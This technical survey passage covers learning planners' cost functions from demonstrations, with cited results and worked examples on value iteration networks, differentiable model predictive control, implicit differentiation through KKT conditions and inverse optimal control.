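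In the main test, Tamar and colleagues trained on 5,000 random obstacle maps of each size, with seven shortest paths per map. They compared the VIN with two networks without planning layers: an ordinary convolutional network and a fully convolutional one whose first filter spans the whole map.

| Map size | Rounds (K) | VIN, success on new maps | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
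|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 36 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network mispredicted 9% of the expert's moves and the VIN 11%, but the VIN reached the goal far more often. Tamar and colleagues suggest that its planning structure confines the errors to less important parts of the route. Sharing the filters between rounds also helped. When the researchers let each of the 20 rounds on 16 × 16 maps learn its own filters, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the same change reduced success from 98.2% to 91.9%.

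They also trained a VIN on overhead images of Mars, where slopes of 10 degrees or more counted as obstacles. The network learned from the images and shortest paths alone, without elevation data or obstacle labels. It succeeded in 84.8% of tests, compared with 90.3% for a planner that used an obstacle detector trained on the true labels. The image layers had evidently learned a good deal from the imitation error about which ground was too steep.

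However, a VIN trained on grids learns its transition filters as well as its rewards, whereas learning a cost function for a known planner changes only the costs. Tamar and colleagues call their networks fundamentally different from inverse reinforcement learning for this reason. An engineer could fix the filters to the robot's real moves so that the imitation error changes only the costs, but if the filters are free, many combinations of rewards and filters can produce the same behaviour. For example, multiplying the reward map by −2 and dividing the filter weights that read it by −2 leaves every output unchanged, so even the sign of the reward can't be determined from the data. The grid networks also had ten filter channels for eight moves, so a channel need not correspond to any real move.

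The VIN uses the same filters at every cell, a limitation that *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes as translation-invariant transitions. The filters can't represent a wall as a place where a move fails, so the VIN has to discourage the move with a low reward. In the maps that Tamar and colleagues plotted, the learned reward was very negative at obstacles, slightly negative on open ground and high at the goal. This is a reasonable cost map for avoiding walls, but it doesn't distinguish moves the robot can't make from moves the expert dislikes. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) found that allowing every action in every state harms performance. In its experiment, the VIN often got trapped in a local minimum of the value function and stopped moving.

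An engineer who knows the transitions can build them into the planner instead of learning them. Tamar and colleagues did this in a test on a children's edition of Wikipedia, taking the transitions from the links between category pages and learning the reward from the search query. Starting from random pages, the VIN completed 346 of 4,000 searches, and a network without planning completed 304. Starting from the root page, where the categories already guide the search, the VIN completed 1,030 of 2,000 and the other network 1,025.

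### Too few rounds, and too many

If the goal is $L$ moves away, value iteration needs at least $L$ rounds before the goal can affect the value of the robot's cell. On the toy map, routes B and C take five moves, including the one into the goal, and route A takes seven. After five rounds, the planner has computed the full costs of B and C, but its value for A is the cost of five road cells plus the placeholder. With a placeholder of 20 and weights of $(1, 2)$, A's value is 25, compared with 6 for B and 5 for C.

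The learner can still imitate the expert, but only by making the other two routes look worse than the placeholder. With the road weight fixed at 1, this requires a grass weight above 22, whereas a finished planner needs only a weight above 3. The imitation loss would be low, but on a new map, a planner with enough rounds would use these costs to choose a route with more than 20 extra cells of road to avoid one cell of grass.

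The number of rounds therefore has to match the length of the longest route, which can be far greater than the width of the map. Some routes through a 100 × 100 maze take 1,800 moves. Tamar and colleagues reduced the number of rounds by first running value iteration on a half-resolution map and feeding the result into the full-resolution one. On 28 × 28 maps, this cut $K$ from 36 to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%.

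Extra rounds take more time and memory. On a map of 100 by 100 cells, 200 rounds produce 16 million $Q$ values. Storing them all takes 64 megabytes for one map, or about 2 gigabytes for a batch of 32.

Depth can also make the error vanish or explode as it propagates back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error from a goal 100 moves away shrinks to 37%, and from 1,800 moves away to about a hundred-millionth. Training can set learned filters to any value, and if they amplify the error by 10% per layer, it grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 layers. Neither problem occurs in plain shortest-path planning with known moves, which has no discounting or learned filters, because each addition passes the error back unchanged.

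### Value iteration with thousands of layers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, made three changes to the VIN, two of them to its transition filters. Their network, DT-VIN, computes a separate filter for each cell from the nearby part of the map, so it can represent a wall as a blocked move. It also forces the weights of each filter to be positive and sum to one, which stops the error from growing as it passes back. Without this constraint, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.

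The third change shortens the path the error has to take. During training, the network predicts the expert's move from intermediate layers as well as the last one, and each prediction adds an imitation loss. For a maze whose shortest path has $l$ moves, the loss applies to every tenth layer from layer $l$ onwards. A 200-move problem in a 600-layer network gets losses at layers 200, 210 and so on up to 600. Removing these extra losses reduced performance, but applying a loss to every layer reduced it even more. A likely reason is that layers before $l$ have to predict a move before any information about the goal has arrived.

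The researchers trained on 25,000 mazes of each size and compared success by the length of the shortest path. Highway VIN, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, added shortcuts between layers and could train with up to 300 layers.

| Maze and path length | VIN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35, up to 100 moves | 68.4% | 90.7% | 100.0% |
| 35 × 35, 200 to 300 moves | 0.0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
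| 100 × 100, up to 600 moves | 45.1% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100 × 100, 600 to 1,200 moves | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 100 × 100, 1,200 to 1,800 moves | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |

On the large mazes, DT-VIN used 5,000 layers. The other two did best with 600 and no better with 5,000, even though 600 layers are too few to carry information about a goal more than 600 moves away, so depth alone isn't enough. On the smaller mazes, DT-VIN with the original fixed filters also did much worse, even with the extra losses.

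On 35 × 35 mazes, a 600-layer DT-VIN needed 53.3 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 12.1 hours to train, while a plain VIN of the same depth needed 4.2 gigabytes and took 8.4 hours. DT-VIN also needs the length of the shortest path for each training example, which a human demonstration may not provide.

In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on these mazes and said that the amount of computation required, not instability, had limited the depth. They tested on mazes drawn from above and first-person views from the game ViZDoom, and left real robots to future work. As of 2026, it is still unclear how much such depth helps outside mazes. The camera-based navigation system from the first section still relies on unrolling, but it unrolls an algorithm other than value iteration.

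### Planners that work by gradient descent

For continuous actions, a planner can start with a rough plan and improve it by gradient descent on the cost. Each step is differentiable, so the learner can unroll these steps too. *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) trained such a planner from camera images. An encoder turns the current image and an image of the goal into lists of numbers, called encodings, and a learned model predicts how each action will change the current encoding. The planner starts from a random sequence of actions and takes 40 gradient steps to bring the predicted final encoding closer to the goal's. The imitation loss is the squared difference between the resulting actions and the expert's. The learner backpropagates this loss through all 40 steps into the encoder and the model.

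The cost function here is the distance between encodings. Training it required a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the square of the distance when distances are large. Without it, the planning error rose as training went on, even when the researchers limited the size of the gradients.

They tested the network in simulation on a point robot and a three-jointed arm that had to reach goals among obstacles. It needed fewer demonstrations than two imitation networks without a planner, though one of these, a recurrent network, performed almost as well when it had more data.

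Srinivas and colleagues then reused the learned distance as the only reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward rose as the algorithm's camera image came closer to the goal image in the learned encoding. On a difficult arrangement of obstacles for the arm, the algorithm reached 69.8% of fixed goals and 71.1% of varying ones. Neither the expert nor any other method in the comparison passed 51.1%. With rewards built from the encodings of the two planner-free networks, the algorithm succeeded less than 5% of the time.

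The learned distance also transferred between robots. After training on a point robot, it served as a reward for a simulated four-legged robot walking around obstacles, and worked much better than plain distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles. To use it with a humanoid, the researchers had to redraw the humanoid as a point robot for the encoder and add a separate reward for staying upright.

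These tests are good evidence that the network learned something about the task as well as how to copy actions. But the learned distance resembles a cost-to-go more than a per-step cost, because the planner compares only the final state with the goal, and the distance is larger for places that require a detour. It reflects how far there is to go, but not which kinds of ground or movement the expert prefers to avoid.

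### Stopping the planner early

A planner that takes 40 steps may not have finished. A single number is enough to show what this does to the derivative. Suppose a car moves sideways by $u$ metres to pass a cyclist, and its cost is $\frac{h}{2}(u - \theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is the preferred shift, which the learner has to find, and $h$ is the curvature. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $\theta$ by $q = 1 - \eta h$ at each step, so after $K$ steps

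$$u_K = \theta + q^K (u_0 - \theta), \qquad \frac{du_K}{d\theta} = 1 - q^K$$

A planner that has converged returns $\theta$ itself, so the derivative of its output with respect to $\theta$ is 1. Suppose the expert shifts by 1 metre, the planner starts from zero, and $q = 0.9$.

| Planner steps | Derivative of the plan | Learned θ (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

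In every row, the car shifts by exactly 1 metre and the imitation loss is zero. The derivative is also exact for the unfinished plan. But with five steps, the planner covers only 41% of the distance, so the learner sets the preferred shift to 2.44 metres to compensate. If an engineer later lets the planner finish, the car will shift by 2.44 metres.

The curvature $h$ can also compensate for stopping the planner early. Suppose the learner adjusts $h$ with $\theta$ fixed at 1. A planner that runs to convergence returns the same plan for any positive $h$, but one stopped early gets closer to the target as $h$ rises toward $1/\eta$, the value at which it arrives in a single step. The learned weight would then depend on the planner's step size instead of on how much the expert cares about the cyclist.

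The effect of stopping early also depends on how far the planner starts from the expert's plan. If it starts at the expert's 1 metre, the loss is zero only when $\theta$ is 1, however few steps the planner takes. Stopping early then slows learning but doesn't bias the result.

Another option is to let the planner finish, take $M$ further steps from the solution, and backpropagate through only those. The plan is then correct, and the derivative, $1 - q^M$, has the right sign but is too small. With a single number, this only shortens the update. With several, it also changes the direction, because the derivative is closer to complete where the cost curves steeply. With $M = 5$, it reaches 97% of its full value where $q = 0.5$ but only 41% where $q = 0.9$. (Differentiating the conditions that hold at the optimum gives the full derivative without any unrolling.)

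Giving the trained planner more steps than it had in training can reveal compensation, because a cost that mainly corrects for early stopping should then produce worse plans. For the arm among obstacles, Srinivas and colleagues found that more steps improved the results. After training on 20,000 demonstrations, the planner's success rate rose from 38.1% with 40 planning steps to 64.4% with 160. A network trained on twice as many demonstrations but limited to 40 steps succeeded in 64.8% of tests, and the expert in 73.1%.

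### Learning driving costs through trajectory optimisation

Sadat, Ren and colleagues at Uber (2019) finished the optimisation first and then unrolled a few steps. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes their planner, which has two stages that share one cost function. The behaviour stage generates many candidate trajectories for staying in the lane or changing lanes, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The trajectory stage then refines it by continuous optimisation. The cost is a weighted sum of 30 terms for factors such as distance to obstacles, yielding to pedestrians, speed and comfort.

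The behaviour stage picks from a list, which has no useful derivative, so a maximum-margin loss trains its weights. For the trajectory stage, the learner backpropagates the squared distance between the planned path and the human's path through the last $M$ gradient steps of the optimisation. In training, this optimisation starts from the human driver's controls. The researchers chose this starting point for stability, and in the scalar example it also removes the bias from stopping early.

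They trained on 12,000 recorded scenes of careful human driving and tested on 1,600 others. The simplest version had one set of 30 weights, and the largest had separate weights for each manoeuvre and time step, 1,890 in all. They used ablations to measure how much each part affected the average distance from the human's position after three seconds.

| Version | Behaviour stage only | With trajectory stage | With unrolled imitation loss as well |
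|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weights | 2.100 m | 2.030 m | 1.992 m |
| 90 weights | 2.070 m | 2.000 m | 1.945 m |
| 1,890 weights | 1.750 m | 1.501 m | 1.495 m |

Backpropagating through the optimiser brought the plans 2 to 3% closer to the human's in the smaller versions and 0.4%, or 6 millimetres, closer in the largest. Running the trajectory stage and using the extra weights each helped more. On a separate set of 5,500 difficult scenes, the unrolled loss reduced the share of the largest version's plans that overlapped an obstacle within three seconds from 0.94% to 0.83%, a difference of about six scenes. Sadat and colleagues scored fixed plans against recordings, so the car never had to respond to the results of its own driving.

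*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the backward pass to the prediction of other traffic. A neural network predicts the paths of the ten nearest road users and proposes a first plan for the car. A Gauss–Newton optimiser then improves this five-second plan by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the problem. The imitation error passes back through the optimiser to the cost weights, the first plan and the predictions. The weights for collisions and red lights stayed fixed at high values so that training couldn't sacrifice safety to match the human driver more closely.

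To save time, they allowed the planner at most two iterations in training but up to 50 in testing. Each training iteration took 40% of the full Gauss–Newton step. If the costs were exactly quadratic, two such iterations would leave 36% of the gap between the first plan and the optimum. In the cyclist example, if the first plan had no shift, the learner would put the preferred shift at 1.56 metres instead of 1. But the network also learns its first plan from human driving. If that plan had a shift of 0.9 metres, the learned shift would be 1.06. How well the cost describes the task therefore depends partly on how good the first plans are.

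Training can also reduce a planning error by changing the predicted traffic. If the car brakes too early, training might lower the weight on braking late or move the other car's predicted position further away. A separate loss on the predictions limits such changes, but the developers want some of them because they want predictions that help the planner.

Huang and colleagues trained on 113,622 short recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They report that their system did better than planning with a separately trained predictor, both when tested against recordings and in a simulation where the car carried out its plans. But the system with the separate predictor also used a cost function fixed in advance, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain came from learning the costs. In the simulation, the other road users replayed their recorded movements and didn't react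 to the car.

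## Differentiating the optimality conditions of a continuous planner

The alternative to unrolling is implicit differentiation, which applies the chain rule to the equations that a finished plan satisfies.

Let the vector $z$ hold all the states and controls of a plan, and let $C(z,\theta)$ be its total cost. Learning the cost is then a two-level problem:

$$\min_\theta\; L(z^*(\theta)) \quad\text{where}\quad z^*(\theta) = \arg\min_z\, C(z,\theta)$$

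The inner problem is to find the plan $z^*(\theta)$, and the outer problem is to choose $\theta$ so that the plan matches the demonstration $z_E$, usually by minimizing the loss $L = \frac12\|z^*(\theta) - z_E\|^2$. The traditional method runs the planner repeatedly, using a derivative-free search to choose each new $\theta$. This is slow with five cost weights and impractical with the thousands of parameters in a neural network.

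### The derivative of a plan

If nothing constrains the plan, the slope of the cost is zero at the minimum: $\nabla_z C(z^*(\theta),\theta) = 0$. This holds for every $\theta$, so the left-hand side doesn't change as $\theta$ changes, and its derivative is also zero:

$$C_{zz}\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} + C_{z\theta} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = -\,C_{zz}^{-1}\,C_{z\theta}$$

The subscripts denote second derivatives. $C_{z\theta}$ is the rate at which the cost's slope at the current plan changes with the parameters, and $C_{zz}$ is the cost's curvature. A given change in slope moves the plan further where the curvature is lower.

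Take the car passing a cyclist again, with a known preferred shift of 1 metre. It now also pays for leaving the centre of its lane, with a weight $\theta$ that the learner has to find. A shift of $u$ metres costs $(u-1)^2 + \theta u^2$. Setting the slope, $2(u-1) + 2\theta u$, to zero gives the plan $u^* = 1/(1+\theta)$. The curvature is $2(1+\theta)$ and the slope changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $2u^*$, so

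$$\frac{du^*}{d\theta} = -\frac{2u^*}{2(1+\theta)} = -\frac{1}{(1+\theta)^2}$$

If the expert shifts by 0.25 metres, the weight must be 3. A learner that starts at $\theta = 1$ plans a shift of 0.5 metres, which is 0.25 metres too far. The derivative of the planned shift with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.25$ at that point, so the derivative of the loss is $0.25 \times (-0.25) = -0.0625$, and gradient descent raises the weight toward 3.

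The formula assumes that the planner has converged. If the planner stops at 0.4 metres when $\theta = 1$, the formula gives $-0.2$ instead of $-0.25$.

### One linear solve for any number of parameters

A plan of 50 steps with four state variables and two controls contains 300 numbers. If a network with 80,000 parameters sets the cost, $dz^*/d\theta$ has 24 million entries. The learner only needs the product of this matrix with the slope of the loss, and it can get that without building the matrix. It first solves one linear system for a vector $p$, called the adjoint, and then multiplies:

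$$C_{zz}\,p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = -\,C_{z\theta}^\top\, p$$

The adjoint $p$ has 300 entries here, however many parameters the network has. To compute $p^\top C_{z\theta}$, the software holds $z$ and $p$ fixed and uses ordinary backpropagation to differentiate the scalar $p^\top \nabla_z C(z,\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$. In the car example at $\theta = 1$, the curvature is 4 and the slope of the loss is 0.25, so $p = 0.25/4 = 0.0625$. Since $C_{z\theta} = 1$, the gradient is $-0.0625$, as before.

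The learner can also avoid building the curvature matrix. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look, Doneva and colleagues, 2020) solves for the adjoint by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of the matrix with vectors. Each product takes one call to the automatic differentiation software. For a plan of 300 numbers, the method needs at most 300 calls if rounding errors are negligible, whereas building the matrix takes 300 calls and the system must still be solved afterward. If the cost is flat in some direction, the matrix has no inverse, so the paper adds a small number to its diagonal. The paper's control example learns a model of the system being controlled rather than a cost, so its contribution to cost learning is the method of differentiation.

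### Adding dynamics and limits

A real plan has to obey the dynamics, and also limits such as a maximum steering angle. Write the dynamics as $g(z) = 0$ and the limits as $h(z) \le 0$. Under fairly standard conditions, the best plan satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) equations:

$$\nabla_z C + \nabla g^\top \nu + \nabla h^\top \eta = 0, \qquad g = 0, \qquad h \le 0, \qquad \eta \ge 0, \qquad \eta_i h_i = 0$$

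The multipliers $\nu$ and $\eta$ measure how fast the lowest cost would change if the constraints shifted slightly. The last equation, called complementarity, means either a limit binds ($h_i = 0$) or its multiplier is zero.

Near the solution, the learner can treat binding limits as equations and ignore the others. Let $A$ hold the gradients of the dynamics and the binding limits, and let $W$ be the curvature of the cost plus that of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. If $\theta$ appears only in the cost, differentiating the equations gives

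$$\begin{bmatrix} W & A^\top \\ A & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} dz^*/d\theta \\ dm/d\theta \end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix} C_{z\theta} \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $m$ stacks the multipliers of those constraints. The bottom row allows the plan to change only in directions that keep the dynamics and binding limits satisfied. The adjoint method works as before, with this larger matrix on the left and the slope of the loss followed by zeros on the right.

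If the car must shift by at least 0.5 metres to pass safely, the plan is still $1/(1+\theta)$ for weights below 1, but for larger weights it is exactly 0.5 and its derivative is zero. The plan therefore cannot match the demonstration at 0.25, and the loss is at least 0.031 for every weight.

The derivative can also be zero when the weight is wrong. If the expert shifts by 0.7 metres, the right weight is about 0.43. A learner that starts with a weight of 3 plans a shift of 0.5 metres, which is 0.2 metres too small, but its gradient is zero.

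### When a constraint starts to bind

At $\theta = 1$, the plan reaches the limit. Its derivative is $-0.25$ on one side and zero on the other, so it is not differentiable there. Once the limit binds, its multiplier is $\eta = \theta - 1$, and the KKT complementarity condition requires $\eta(u - 0.5) = 0$. Differentiating this condition gives $\eta\,du + (u - 0.5)\,d\eta = 0$. At $\theta = 1$ both coefficients are zero, so this equation becomes $0 = 0$ and the linear system of differentiated KKT equations no longer has a unique solution.

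In *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, Yu and Wang (2026) bound how fast the plan can change at such points. They study how to learn cost weights from observed trajectories when the dynamics are linear, each control has an upper and a lower limit, the cost features are convex, and the cost includes a penalty on the squared size of the controls. They prove that the plan changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights, and that this multiple falls as the penalty rises. A plan in this setting can have kinks, but it can't jump as a discrete route does. In the car example, the same argument bounds the size of the slope by 1, which is its actual size at $\theta = 0$.

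A common way to smooth the kinks is to replace the limit with a log barrier, a cost that grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit. For the car, the planner minimises $(u-1)^2 + \theta u^2 - \kappa\log(u - 0.5)$. The barrier changes the KKT equations so that the product of the multiplier and the remaining distance to the limit equals $\kappa$ instead of zero, so neither can be zero. The table compares the plan and its derivative with and without the barrier.

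| Weight θ | No limit | Limit at 0.5 | Barrier, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 (−0.444) | 0.667 (−0.444) | 0.685 (−0.416) |
| 1 | 0.500 (−0.250) | 0.500 (undefined) | 0.550 (−0.138) |
| 3 | 0.250 (−0.063) | 0.500 (0) | 0.505 (−0.002) |

The barrier smooths the jump in the derivative, but it also moves the plan by up to 5 centimetres in these examples. At a weight of 3, the derivative has the right sign but is very small. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.1 makes it about seven times larger and moves the plan to 0.543.

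Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, show how smoothing affects training, using a simulated object with limited acceleration. They learn one weight, for tracking a reference path that the object can't quite follow. With little or no smoothing, gradient descent stalled where constraints started or stopped binding. With enough smoothing, it reached the best weight, 1.1, from starting points of both 0.1 and 10.

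### Differentiable model predictive control

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez et al., 2018) applied implicit differentiation to a model predictive controller. The planner approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic around its current plan. A backward recursion through the time steps solves this simpler problem exactly. The planner then repeats both steps around the improved plan until the plan stops changing.

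At that point, the approximate problem's optimality equations also hold for the original problem. The adjoint system has the form of a linear-quadratic planning problem too, with the slope of the imitation loss replacing the linear part of the cost. So the planner can get the gradient by running its own recursion once more, which takes time proportional to the number of steps. A general-purpose solver that ignored this structure would take time that grows with the cube of that number. Any control at its upper or lower limit stays fixed in the backward pass, just as the binding limit fixed the car's shift.

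Their first imitation test used simulated experts with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The learner was given the cost and had to recover the dynamics by matching the expert's plans. From eight random starting points, half of the runs found the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. The others settled in local minima far from the true dynamics, even though every inner planning problem was convex.

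The main tests used a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, with a model predictive controller as the expert. The learner saw only the expert's planned controls and each plan's starting state. Amos and colleagues tried three versions:

- With the dynamics known, the learner had to find the cost, which was a weighted distance to a goal state. Learning the weights and the goal together was unstable, so they switched between the two every ten passes through the data.
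- With the cost known, the learner had to find physical quantities such as mass, length and gravity. It performed as well as a standard method that fits the dynamics to observed changes of state, which the imitation learner never used.
- With both unknown, the learner adjusted the cost and the physical quantities together.

In nearly every case, training reduced the imitation loss well below that of a recurrent neural network without a planner. Amos and colleagues report that the learner often recovered the expert's cost and dynamics. These conditions were favourable because the expert was a planner of the same form, so some parameter setting matched it exactly.

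As with value iteration networks, learning the dynamics as well as the cost makes a low imitation loss harder to interpret. Suppose a command of $u$ moves the car by $bu$ metres, so the cost is $(bu-1)^2 + \theta u^2$. The planner chooses $u = 0.25$ both when $b = 1$ and $\theta = 3$ and when $b = 2$ and $\theta = 4$, so the learner can't determine which pair is right from the command alone.

### Checking the equations without planning

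A learner can also skip planning during training. If the demonstration is optimal, it satisfies the KKT equations under the expert's cost. In what is often called inverse KKT, the learner inserts the demonstration into these equations and looks for the weights and multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. When the cost is a weighted sum of features and the only constraints are equations such as the dynamics, the unknowns enter linearly, and a single least-squares calculation finds them. As with the suboptimality loss, the learner must also exclude the solution where all the weights are zero.

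In the car example, the slope of the cost at the expert's 0.25 metres is $0.5\theta - 1.5$, which is zero at the correct weight of 3. If measurement errors turn two demonstrations of this manoeuvre into 0.15 and 0.35 metres, least squares gives a weight of 2.45, for which the plan is 0.29 metres. The two-level method averages the two shifts and still gives 3. More demonstrations with errors of the same size wouldn't correct the least-squares weight.

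The bias arises because the slope at a demonstration equals the distance from the plan multiplied by the curvature:

$$2(u_E - 1) + 2\theta u_E = 2(1+\theta)\,(u_E - u^*)$$

The learner can therefore reduce the slope by lowering the curvature, here by choosing too small a weight, even if the plan moves away from the data.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) say in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that the problem is serious in practice. They cite an earlier test on a two-jointed arm in which noise of only 0.1 degrees led to large errors in both the weights and the trajectories. They also observe that researchers who use inverse KKT on human motion rarely replan with the weights they find. Replanning would show whether those weights reproduce the motion.

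Their alternative keeps the imitation loss but solves for the weights, the plan and the multipliers at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta,\,z,\,\nu}\; \tfrac12\|z - z_E\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_z C(z,\theta) + \nabla g(z)^\top\nu = 0, \quad g(z) = 0$$

Here the plan must satisfy the KKT equations exactly, and the noisy demonstration appears only in the distance between it and the plan. The solver needs one complete plan to start from, but it doesn't have to finish a plan for each trial value of the weights.

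Bečanović and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that reached for a target in 1.2 seconds. The cost was a weighted sum of five terms, such as joint speed and torque. They added noise with a scale between 0.1 and 10 degrees to a single optimal motion and tried to recover the weights from the result. The method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a two-level method that searched without derivatives. The error in the recovered motion rose roughly in proportion to the noise. At some noise levels, the recovered motion was accurate but the weights were not, because some cost terms had similar effects.

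The fifteenfold speedup comes from using derivatives as well as from solving everything at once. Bečanović and colleagues point out that the two-level method could also use implicit differentiation, but they didn't time that version. They also left out joint and torque limits. Because maxima and saddle points satisfy the same equations as minima, their method could return a motion that isn't optimal under the learned cost, though this didn't happen in these simulations.

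### Learning from recorded arm movements

Another approach removes the weights from the search. A motion satisfies the KKT equations for some set of weights only if the gradients of the cost terms and constraints are linearly dependent at that motion. If these gradients are the columns of a matrix $J(z)$, dependence means $\det(J^\top J) = 0$. The learner can search the motions that satisfy this equation for the one closest to the demonstration, then work out the weights.

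Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, explain why gradient-based solvers struggle with this version. The determinant is never negative, so it is at a minimum wherever it is zero, and its gradient there is also zero. Writing the constraint $x = 0$ as $x^2 = 0$ causes the same problem. The solutions are identical, but the slope of $x^2$ is zero at $x = 0$, so the solver has no direction to follow.

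Their Riemannian method treats the optimal motions as a smooth curved surface and moves along it towards the demonstration. Each position on the surface is given by a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Moving requires the derivative of the plan with respect to these weights, which is the KKT derivative given earlier, restricted to directions that the constraints allow. In effect, the method solves the original two-level problem with an implicit gradient. It handles joint and torque limits with a log barrier.

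Dahmani and colleagues compared the Riemannian method with the classical two-level method on five recorded arm movements by one person, using a planar model with two joints and seven cost terms. The Riemannian method took 26.7 seconds on average and the classical one 100.2 seconds, though the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 50.5 seconds. The errors in the joint angles were almost equal, averaging 4.2 and 4.4 degrees, apparently excluding the fifth movement. On the fifth, the errors were 8.7 and 19.9 degrees, which the researchers attribute to missing cost terms.

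For four of the five movements, both methods gave the largest weight to the distance from the bar the person was pointing at. For the fifth, they found quite different weights, which suggests several local minima. The test is small, but none of the other recent studies discussed here fits costs to recorded human motion.

### Faster and more robust solvers

Much of the other 2026 work aims to compute plans and their derivatives faster, and the parameters it learns are often not costs inferred from an expert. The lapanda solver by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the imitation setting. It replaces exact constraints with a penalty for violating them, and raises the penalty when progress is too slow. It then finds the adjoint of the last penalised problem by conjugate gradients. Once the solver has converged, the error in the derivative is at most proportional to one over the penalty.

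On a mathematical test problem with 1,000 variables, lapanda computed the derivative in 37 milliseconds using 5.3 megabytes, while a version that built the full KKT matrix took 218 milliseconds and used 80 megabytes. Chen and colleagues also trained planners for a cart with a pole, a quadrotor and a robot arm to imitate simulated teachers. The learned parameters for the arm included one that affects an obstacle constraint, so these experiments test imitation through a planner in general, not just cost learning.

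Zhang and colleagues' solver runs on a graphics processor. Their experiments tune costs by reinforcement learning, so the error comes from a reward rather than an expert's trajectory. In one experiment, a network set the costs of a controller for a full-size racing car. The car completed all four trials on a track with puddles, but spun out in all four when the same controller used hand-tuned costs. This is good evidence that useful gradients can pass through a constrained planner to its costs, but the learned costs reflect the reward and the simulator, not a driver's preferences.

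Which solver is fastest depends on how many problems the computer handles at once. In Chen and colleagues' quadrotor test, computing one plan and its derivative took 1.45 milliseconds with lapanda and 24 milliseconds with TurboMPC on a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues' smoothed version of TurboMPC also took twice as long as acados, an established solver for ordinary processors, when solving one problem at a time. With 1,024 problems in parallel, it was 13.9 times faster than acados and 7.1 times faster than the software from Amos and colleagues. A graphics processor is therefore better suited to training on many demonstrations than to a small robot that replans one motion at a time.

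Dependent constraints cause a different kind of failure. If two constraints have the same gradient at the plan, their multipliers aren't unique and the KKT matrix is singular. In Chen and colleagues' test with a rectangular obstacle, acados failed to converge for this reason. Lapanda succeeded, although its theory doesn't cover the case. *ODYN* (Rojas, Papatheodorou and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that tolerates dependent constraints when the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear, and provides it as a differentiable layer for neural networks. The layer performs the planning step, and the user chooses what to learn.

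Implicit differentiation can also train a network that proposes motions while the task cost stays fixed. In *Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) use an optimiser to improve each proposal during training and backpropagate the error through the optimised motion to the network. Average success on seven simulated tasks rose from 79.9% with imitation alone to 91.7%. After training, the robot no longer needs the optimiser, whereas a learned cost function still needs a planner to minimise it.

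## Why the optimisation can stall or settle on a bad cost

A correct derivative describes the loss only near the current costs. Whether many small steps lead to good costs depends on the loss's overall shape, which differs between the methods covered so far. The table assumes the cost is a weighted sum of features.

| Loss | Shape as a function of the weights | Where training can stop |
|---|---|---|
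| Margin loss | Convex | At the global minimum, with suitable steps |
| Action likelihood through a hard shortest path | A convex part plus a concave part | Local minima as well |
| Route error | Piecewise constant | Almost anywhere, unless a substitute supplies a slope |
| Trajectory error | Generally non-convex | Local minima and nearly flat regions |

### The concave part of the action loss

For one recorded step, the action loss is

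$$L = \frac{Q(x,u^*)}{\alpha} + \log\sum_u \exp(z_u), \qquad z_u = -\frac{Q(x,u)}{\alpha}$$

As shown earlier, each $Q$ is concave, so the first term is too, and each $z_u$ is convex. The function $F(z) = \log\sum_u \exp(z_u)$ is also convex, and it rises whenever any $z_u$ rises. For a point $w_t = tw + (1-t)w'$ between two weight vectors,

$$F(z(w_t)) \;\le\; F\big(t\,z(w) + (1-t)\,z(w')\big) \;\le\; t\,F(z(w)) + (1-t)\,F(z(w'))$$

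The first inequality holds because each $z_u$ is convex and $F$ never falls as $z_u$ rises, and the second holds because $F$ is convex. So the second term of the loss is convex.

The concave part can trap the optimisation. In a redrawn version of the toy map, routes A and B begin with the same move and fork later, while C begins with a different move. The expert still takes A, and the road weight and temperature are both 1.

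| Grass weight | Q of the expert's first move | Q of the other move | Loss for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 0.31 |

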